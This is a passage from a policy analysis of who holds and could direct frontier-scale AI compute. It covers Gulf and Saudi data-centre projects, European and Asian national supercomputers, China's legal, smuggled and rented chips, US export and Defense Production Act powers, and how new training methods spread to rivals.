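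The American government has strong control over future deliveries. It could remove a company from the list or let the approval of G42 and Core42 lapse in April. It has much less control over chips already in Abu Dhabi, because cancelling an export approval doesn't switch them off and the rule doesn't provide for a remote shutdown. To stop a sprint on installed hardware, the government would have to work through the American companies that operate the site, or threaten to withhold later chips, spare parts and other support. That threat would be serious over several years but might not stop a three-month run in time.

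The requirement that G42 become a US company or reapply also affects which actors could scale a new method quickly. Becoming a US company would bring G42, the UAE's largest AI firm, more directly under American law. Otherwise, G42 would need Washington's approval again before it could complete the campus with its own chips.

### The March strikes and the redesign of the campus

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two sources told Reuters that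 the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising them. It would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of one site of about 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and backup power and cooling. They might also put the most sensitive systems, including military ones, inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection.

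These changes are not final. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and couldn't establish how close the government was to a new plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned, with the details under continuous review. A month later, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said the company remained committed to the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia sells the chips, so it would probably say that even if some customers had doubts.

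A dispersed campus would be harder to destroy but less convenient for pretraining, especially if each site were small. At the density Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE's later buildings, a site of about 145 MW could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 90 days, and the planned 5 GW could include many such sites. If the UAE instead built dozens of small, hardened data centres, the same number of chips would suit reinforcement learning better than a large pretraining run.

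Smaller projects have also changed their plans. Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, said his company had first considered building a single centre, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). He argued that the war had increased demand for AI under national control. He said about 70 per cent of what Aleria's customers do doesn't need such control, but the remaining 30 per cent is the most critical.

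### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, is at an earlier stage. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched it in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Nvidia announced plans to supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells, which would equal about 45,000 H100e. In October 2026, The National described this first batch as the first stage of a plan for up to 500 MW, but did not report how many of the chips were running.

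Humain and Nvidia announced a further agreement that month for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs.

| Part of the October agreement | Approximate H100e | Start date | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 MW, about 6,000 Blackwell GPUs | 15,000 | Last quarter of 2026 | Humain's cloud customers |
| 50 MW of Vera Rubin GPUs | 110,000 | June 2027 | An unnamed American client |
| 20 MW of Vera Rubin GPUs | 44,000 | July or August 2027 | Humain's cloud customers |

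The Vera Rubin conversions are rough because they assume the same compute per megawatt as Epoch AI's projection for the later buildings at Stargate UAE. The Vera Rubin parts of the agreement also depend on final contracts. If all the chips arrive, the American client will have about two thirds of the compute in the agreement. Humain would keep about 59,000 H100e for its own cloud, or a little over 100,000 if the original 18,000 Blackwells are separate and in operation. If Humain used the larger total for a single job, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about nine months.

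Humain aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), then 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 84 MW is less than 3 per cent of the 2030 target. Humain is also developing a campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, where DataVolt will own and operate the buildings. The first phase should reach 360 MW, but only 100 MW was under construction in October. Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of that, arriving in stages from the end of 2027. It would install its own computing equipment, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

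In Saudi Arabia, too, power plans are far ahead of chips. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for about 25 MW of GPUs, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, 25 MW of data centre and chips would cost about $950 million, so the GPU loan would pay for less than a third of it.

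Humain plans to sign customers first and use their contracts to attract finance. This makes sense commercially but leaves less uncommitted compute for the Saudi state. Its chips also need American approval, and Saudi Arabia doesn't have the exemption the UAE received in July. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that the UAE is the only Middle Eastern state with one. The war has also reached Saudi Arabia. In October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and days later the kingdom postponed its main investment conference.

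### Compute sovereignty in Europe and Asia

A data centre on national territory gives a government only one kind of control. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) separates three levels: where the compute is, which country's company provides it, and which country's company makes the chips. Stargate UAE is in the UAE and its chips probably belong to an Emirati company, but American companies will operate it and Nvidia designs the chips.

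The same three researchers had earlier conducted a census of GPUs in public clouds. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises how they divided the world into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure for AI development, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished systems, and a "Compute Desert" with no significant AI compute. The census is useful for finding out where customers can rent GPUs, but less so for counting the firms and states that could scale a new method quickly, because it leaves out government supercomputers and the private fleets of frontier labs.

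*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds a more practical criterion, which is whether an operator can observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out without relying too heavily on outsiders. By that criterion, some much smaller public supercomputers do better than the Gulf campuses. The table uses figures that governments and operators published in 2025, so it may miss chips installed since.

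| Place | National compute | Approximate H100e | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | JUPITER, in Germany: about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips | 24,000 | Research groups and some companies |
| France | The newest part of Jean Zay: 1,456 H100s | 1,500 | Researchers and start-ups |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, in Bristol: 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 | Researchers |
| India | About 38,000 subsidised GPUs of several types | Perhaps 38,000 | Start-ups, researchers and government bodies |
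| Japan | ABCI 3.0: 6,128 H200s | 6,100 | Researchers and companies |
| South Korea | About 13,000 GPUs that the government bought in 2025 | 26,000 | Selected AI developers and researchers |

These machines total about 100,000 H100e, which is half a per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and less than a fifth of what SpaceXAI was using at the time. Even if their governments cooperated, they couldn't easily use the machines for a single pretraining run, because the chips are thousands of kilometres apart.

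By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with services for AI developers. Its planned gigafactories would be much bigger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If it used chips like those at Stargate UAE, one gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100e, almost as much compute as the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The EU wanted four or five gigafactories but had none at the end of 2025.

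France has Europe's strongest independent AI developer, Mistral. In 2025 the company announced plans to install 18,000 Blackwell chips near Paris, or about 45,000 H100e. It also joined Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the UAE's MGX in a plan for a 1.4 GW campus outside the city, whose first phase is due in 2028. French companies and the French state would share decisions about the campus with Emirati investors and would still depend on Nvidia for chips.

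In Britain, the largest new sites are for American tenants. Nscale's planned site at Loughton would have about 58,000 H100e for Microsoft, more than ten times the compute of Isambard-AI. British law applies to both, but the government has much more direct control over what runs on Isambard-AI, which is publicly funded, than over what Microsoft runs at Loughton.

India's programme pays part of the cost when start-ups and researchers rent GPUs from private data centres. This helps many small users, but the chips are spread across several providers rather than in one cluster. In 2025, the largest allocation the government announced for a model developer was 4,096 H100s, for the start-up Sarvam AI.

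Japan has private compute in addition to the public machine in the table. The telecoms company SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and its subsidiary SB Intuitions trains Japanese language models.

South Korea has larger plans and several capable teams. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. If most were Blackwells, they would equal about 600,000 H100e, but they would be split among five owners, some of which wanted them for factories and robots. The government had chosen five groups, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to develop national models. Korea might therefore be able to support an independent sprint sooner than the Gulf states, if enough of the chips were in one cluster and its owner let a model developer use them.

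### Independent sprinters or American hosts

The evidence from the Gulf mostly supports the second description. Saudi Arabia's October agreement reserves its largest block of chips for an American client, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE. The UAE has presented its dependence as a deliberate choice. Al Otaiba said his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

The UAE has its own model developers. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest openly available models of 2023, on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 0.5% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. An Atlantic Council report from May 2026, described in The National, rated the UAE an "advanced AI power", just below the think tank's top category, mainly for its progress in deployment, infrastructure and building an AI industry.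 The UAE could still improve quickly at model development by hiring researchers, but a new team would have to learn to run a cluster many times larger than the one that trained Falcon.

The case for independence is that a host government could take over the compute on its territory in an emergency. The UAE controls the land and the electricity, and its national security adviser controls G42, so it could probably take over the first 200 MW within days. If it also had a method ten times as efficient as today's and a team able to use it, it could match a 10²⁷ FLOP run under the old method in less than two weeks.

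However, the UAE would lose access to future American chips and might immediately lose the American operators. The chips would also be near an air base that has already come under attack, and the UAE would be quarrelling with its main military partner during an unresolved conflict with Iran. A government would accept this only if it thought the new method was worth more than the alliance and was confident that its own researchers could use it. Cutting off OpenAI's access would be easier than replacing it. Even that would do little to stop OpenAI from scaling a new method quickly elsewhere, because 253,000 H100e would be only about 5 per cent of its projected compute at the end of 2026.

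Governments in Europe and Asia could clear their public supercomputers for a national effort without evicting an American tenant, but these machines have far too few chips for a frontier-size run. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a few of them match the results of one. JUPITER could then match a 10²⁷ FLOP run under the old method in about four months, if its chips performed as well as those in the earlier calculations. South Korea's 13,000 government GPUs have slightly more compute, but the state divided them among three cloud companies, so it would be hard to use them all to train one model.

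JUPITER is the best candidate among the machines in the table because nearly all its chips are on one network. Its owners would still need people who could run the new method. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. A job using all of JUPITER would run on eight times as many chips.

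## What China and the United States could direct

Only the United States and China have jurisdiction over enough AI chips for several frontier-size training runs at once. American companies own most of the world's compute, but the US government owns very little and would need the companies' cooperation or a legal order to direct how theirs is used. Chinese companies own far less, but the Chinese government already tells them which foreign chips they may buy and, to some extent, what to run on them.

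### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share run from about 5 per cent to 21 per cent, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from data on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that companies based in China have legally bought Nvidia chips equal to 400,000 H100e since 2022. Huawei's chips are harder to count, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia had sold at least 12 million H100e by the end of 2025, and 4 per cent of that is about 500,000. Huawei may have produced more relative to Nvidia in earlier years, so a range of 500,000 to 1 million H100e seems reasonable for its chips. Chinese companies would then have owned 0.9 to 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 5 to 7 per cent of the world's stock.

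*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts computing power by location instead, and finds about 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It covers about 500 clusters that researchers could identify by early 2025, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also places almost three quarters of advanced clusters in the United States as of May 2025, but may be using the same data.

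Smuggled chips explain part of the gap. A count by location includes any that researchers find in China, while Epoch AI's count of chips held by official Chinese owners excludes them. Adding Epoch AI's separate estimate for smuggling would raise China's share to between 6 and 15 per cent. The location data are also older and less complete. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, neither method counts them as Chinese.

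China's official statistics are close to the owner data. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports 788 exaflops of 16-bit compute for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. If that figure is also 16-bit, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, compared with a world stock of probably around 40 million at the time.

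The 21 per cent figure comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put the United States' share at 46 per cent, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Both figures cover computing capacity in general, including ordinary servers, so they are weak evidence about training runs.

H100e may also understate what China could do with a method that relies on inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American limits on arithmetic speed, so each chip counts as only about 0.15 H100e. But its memory is faster than an H100's, and memory speed often limits inference.

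### Who holds the chips

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest user of Chinese data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 facilities totalling over 24 GW and found that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of that capacity. By the end of 2026, ByteDance should have 5.3 GW, Alibaba 3.9 GW, Tencent 2.4 GW, Baidu 1.1 GW and Huawei 1.0 GW, according to World Journal's summary of this research, *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of computing, so they can't be converted into H100e at the rates used for OpenAI or CoreWeave.

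ByteDance rents nearly all its capacity, but mostly as buildings with power and cooling, where the tenant normally installs its own servers. Its Chinese landlords therefore have less say over its chips than Amazon has over the chips Anthropic uses.

The state telecom carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) still own a third of China's data-centre capacity. Local governments sponsored many of the newer AI centres. A government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025).

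Domestic chips probably make up at least half of the compute that Chinese companies acquired legally, although counting smuggled Nvidia chips could bring that share below half. Goldman Sachs, cited by World Journal, expects domestic designs to exceed 50 per cent of accelerator shipments in 2026. It also estimates that they deliver only 10 to 30 per cent as much compute per watt as imported chips and cost two to four times as much per unit of compute. David Feith, who argues for strict export controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

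### Idle centres and scarce chips

In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the new local centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months. Local governments had built the centres to attract investment, often without customers, in remote provinces with cheap electricity. The industry ministry was working with the three carriers on a national network to sell the surplus, with common technical standards by 2028.

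The plan has since grown. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists a national computing network among six infrastructure priorities. The network will have three tiers, with delays of one, five and 20 milliseconds. But demand has grown too, with China's models processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, according to Global Times.

By the second half of 2026, good chips were scarce and poor ones were still underused. Liang (2026) blames the idle capacity on incompatible software, weak coordination between supply and demand, and poor scheduling in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said in November that surplus and shortage existed together, with chips of the wrong model, in the wrong region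 or free at the wrong hour. At about the same time, a Tencent cloud executive claimed that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китайский рынок вычислительных мощностей сталкивается со структурным дисбалансом* (2026). Both men sell computing services, but prices support their claims. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in October, three times as much as a year earlier.

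High vacancy rates are consistent with this, because a vacant data hall usually has no servers in it. Goldman Sachs found that customers were moving into new Chinese data centres more slowly than expected, partly because they couldn't get chips. The vacant halls therefore have spare space and power, but only the underused local centres have spare compute.

### Why the small centres don't add up

China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September 2026, according to Pogled.info. If each had exactly 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which have about a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, one centre could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, half of what GPT-4 took. If Beijing pooled all 52, it would have about 170,000 H100e, roughly half of what a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs in that time. The total could be much higher if some centres have far more than 10,000 chips, but those are probably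 the ones that ByteDance and Alibaba already keep busy, rather than underused centres that Beijing could pool.

A network with a 20-millisecond delay can send a customer's request to whichever centre has room, but that isn't enough for a pretraining run, which also has to move terabytes between sites at every exchange. The centres also contain different chips, and code written for Nvidia's software must be converted to run on Huawei's. A team could spend most of a 90-day window getting a mixed fleet to train one model reliably.

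Such a fleet would be more useful for the smaller trials before a final run, or for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, which the centres could do separately.

China is also building larger sites. Envision, a green-technology company, opened a campus in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Applying Goldman Sachs's 10 to 30 per cent for domestic chips to OpenAI's compute per gigawatt gives between 180,000 and 540,000 H100e for the full campus. The top half of that range would be enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 90 days. The article doesn't include a chip count or how much of the 2 GW is running, so such a run is a possibility for later years.

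### American export rules and Chinese import rules

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, and the US banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20. Washington restricted the H20 too in April 2025, which led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge, but promised licences again in July, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). By then Beijing had become reluctant and discouraged companies from buying the H20.

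The Biden administration's diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, capped chip imports for most other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap for a middle-tier country as 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits it works on. An H100 scores 15,832, so the cap was about 50,000 H100s. Approved American cloud companies could build beyond the cap. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

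President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and a licensing rule followed in January. The rule capped shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use and required every chip to be tested in the United States (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

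ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 deliveries in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the electricity to run them. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. That many chips could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a little more than GPT-4's training run used.

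Another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is more compute than all the Nvidia chips Chinese companies legally bought from 2022 to 2025, and enough for almost two 10²⁷ FLOP runs. The count is somewhat doubtful because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, which would be $4,000 a chip if it covered the whole stockpile. Either Nvidia recorded most sales of the stockpiled chips in other quarters or as sales to other buyers, or the sources' count is too high.

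If the stockpile is real, it is the fastest way for China to gain a frontier-size cluster. The chips would need about 860 megawatts. China has vacant data halls, but many were built for ordinary servers and may not handle such dense equipment. CoreWeave took between a few weeks and three months to install new chips, so China could perhaps have 320,000 H200s working together three to six months after Beijing approved the imports, and could then start a 90-day training run.

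Further supply of these chips looks doubtful. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. Such cards usually lack the fast links between chips that large training runs need, so they would mostly add inference capacity.

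### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. The high end would be four times China's legal stock of Nvidia chips.

According to Epoch AI, the estimate comes from a simulation based on indictments and investigative journalism. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment through a front company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Trade records provide a separate check on the Malaysian route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including the server, the $3.2 billion difference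 would buy around 80,000 to 110,000 chips.

None of this evidence is a statistical sample. Investigators find the smuggling that fails, and the simulation's figure for how much succeeds is a guess. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its total for China as accurate only to within a factor of ten, and cites smuggling and remote access as the main reasons.

Smuggled chips would be awkward to use in a single rapid project because they probably arrive in small lots through many resellers, and Nvidia doesn't repair them. In 2025 Bloomberg found plans for data centres in Xinjiang that would use 115,000 restricted chips in total, but the plans didn't show that anyone had the chips. Once smuggled chips are in China, though, the US has no legal means of switching them off.

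### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could usually rent them. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds, in addition to the data-centre space they lease abroad for themselves, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts their cloud access between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is presumably close to everything American cloud companies had left after supplying American labs, so it is the most that Chinese companies could have rented and poor evidence of how much they used. Even 670,000 H100e would be enough for two 10²⁷ FLOP runs if the chips were in large clusters.

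The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas and 7 per cent through smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

In mid-November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip ban by renting compute from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. In 90 days, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/400 of GPT-6 Astra's estimated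 total.

The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such a customer. The bureau expected it to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing arrangements have a 90-day transition, which is long enough for one training run. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to review their customers in that time.

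The rule has fairly large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there haven't been exported. A Chinese company might also rent several hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers, although that wouldn't give it a cluster for pretraining. A court may strike down the rule, too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it.

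The sources of Chinese compute differ in size and in who could take them away:

| Source | Approximate H100e | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally, 2022–2025 | 400,000 | Beijing |
| Huawei chips, to the end of 2025 | 0.5–1 million | Beijing |
| Smuggled chips, 2024–2025 | 0.3–1.6 million | Beijing |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000, on anonymous evidence | Beijing, by refusing import |
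| Chips rented abroad, early 2026 | 0.7–9 million | Cloud companies, host governments and Washington |

### What Beijing could order

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is the best evidence of how closely it directs private companies. Officials persuaded companies to turn down H200s they wanted, and later told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training but should prefer domestic chips for inference. Few Western governments try to influence which processor a company uses for which job.

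China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 also allows the state to requisition civilian property once the national legislature has declared a mobilisation. Beijing would hardly need this power over the carriers, which it owns, and probably not over ByteDance or Alibaba, whose managers know that regulators punished technology companies that resisted them in 2020 and 2021.

But stopping a purchase is much easier than making competitors share a cluster and a secret training method. Even after Beijing set a national strategy, local officials built hundreds of data centres that duplicated one another and didn't work together.

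The most likely Chinese sprint would therefore use one company's chips and researchers, and the state would find it more hardware. If ByteDance had a fifth of the legally bought and domestic chips, matching its share of data-centre capacity, it had 180,000 to 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would then take it 100 to 160 days. Once installed, half of the Hong Kong stockpile would cut that to less than 90 days.

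### What the US government owns

The Energy Department has the government's largest known computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois have another 101,000 older or slower chips between them. Even if every chip matched an H100, the three machines would have less than half the 320,000 needed to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 90 days. They also have different architectures and are in different states, and El Capitan's main purpose is simulating nuclear weapons.

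The department has larger plans. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and Equinox, a companion system of 10,000 chips. Together they would equal about 275,000 H100e and could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 105 days. The project relies partly on industry investment, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners, so the government may not get all of the computing time.

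National laboratories have excellent supercomputing staff but haven't trained a frontier language model. To move quickly, the government would need one of the leading labs to share its method and people, and that lab would already have more chips than the government does.

### What the US government could compel

The simplest way for Washington to get a training run is to pay for one. A run the size of Astra's would cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, which the government can afford. The harder part would be finding a cluster that isn't already committed to someone else.

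Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them before other work. The act's definition of national defence includes energy and critical infrastructure. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, but the government uses the priority system routinely when it is in force. The Defense Department places around 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies.

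Suppose the Pentagon sent Amazon such an order for 320,000 H100e of cloud capacity for 90 days. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, Amazon would normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on its priority level. If Amazon accepted, it would have to serve the Pentagon before Anthropic and its other customers, and the act would protect it from their claims for breach of contract. If Amazon cooperated and the method was ready, the run could start about a month after the order and finish about four months after it. Six weeks of trials would delay the finish to more than five months after the order.

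The order would work less well against a company that doesn't rent out chips. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it provides only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. This would seem to protect Meta's clusters, though Meta will lose that protection for any compute it starts renting out. SpaceX has already lost it for a large part of Colossus. A research cluster at OpenAI or Anthropic would be a harder case, because both sell access to finished models but neither normally sells frontier training runs.

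The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities directly, which could get around the own-use exception. Presidents have barely used that power since the Cold War, apart from keeping masks and gloves in the country in 2020, and a company would probably challenge its use in court. The president also cannot use the act to compel people to work. Section 101 excludes employment contracts, so the researchers who understood the method could resign.

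General Motors is an encouraging but limited precedent for the government. President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act on 27 March 2020 to make the company produce ventilators. GM signed a contract on 8 April and delivered 30,000 of them by around the end of August, but it had already begun the work voluntarily before Trump invoked the act. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which wouldn't allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic still refused, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk instead of using the act, and the company sued.

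The US government would have a much weaker legal basis for taking over a data centre. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The selective-service law still lets the president seize a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers articles and materials, and a training run is a service. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act mainly covers foreign interests, so the government could use it to block a foreign tenant but not to give Google's chips to the Pentagon.

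President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 without statutory authority. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, on 2 June. A cluster of 640,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 45 days. An unlawful seizure could therefore last long enough to finish the run, if the engineers kept operating the cluster and no judge stopped the work sooner.

### Legal reach and direction compared

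Washington has legal reach over about three quarters of the world's AI compute, counted by either owner or location. It is best able to block the use of compute, by refusing export licences or ordering American cloud companies to drop a foreign customer. Making a company run a particular training job is slower and depends on the company's staff. Beijing can direct its companies with less legal argument, but they have perhaps a tenth as much compute, on less efficient chips, and Washington might be able to cut off the part they rent.

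If the US government commandeered a Google cluster and had Google's researchers run the job, the number of possible sprinters would stay the same, because Google could already have sprinted alone. In China, state help might let a company reach frontier size when its own chips wouldn't be enough, so Beijing could add a sprinter that a count of companies able to sprint alone would not include. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Beijing would need to import the Hong Kong chips first.

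## How fast a new method reaches other holders

A firm or state with enough chips still has to know a new method before it can scale it. The best recent example of how fast a method spreads is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a model that beat o1-preview on a mathematics exam.

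Ten weeks is a little less than the 14 weeks a lab with 640,000 H100s might need for a whole sprint. But the ten weeks are counted from OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that.

### How methods spread

A new method spreads fastest through publication, because a capable team can start its trials the day a full recipe appears. If the discoverer releases the model's weights, others can use the model without training it themselves. It controls both routes and will avoid them if it wants to keep its lead.

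A rival can also distill a model by collecting its answers to many prompts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude this way. The estimate assumes 10,000 tokens in each of the at least 10 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges. Google has complained that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

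Distillation can take very little compute. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 4 billion tokens from its own reasoning model, R1. One pass over that much text with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 540 hours on one H100 at the rate used in the chip table. The 32-billion-parameter model then scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics exam, against R1's 79.8, but a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. Distillation also requires access to the model, so rivals can't copy a new model this way if a lab uses it only internally.

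While a method is secret, rivals have to hire people who know it, steal it or work it out themselves. Researchers can change employers quickly, and California, where several leading labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. A recruit can explain what worked but can't legally bring the code.

A rival could also steal the code. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the company's AI supercomputers. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had read internal discussions among OpenAI employees about the company's technology. Neither case shows that a rival trained a model with a stolen method, but a successful theft might never become public.

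Independent discovery gets easier once people know that something is possible. In 2021 a small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their system scored 80.3 on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute.

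### How rivals reproduced o1

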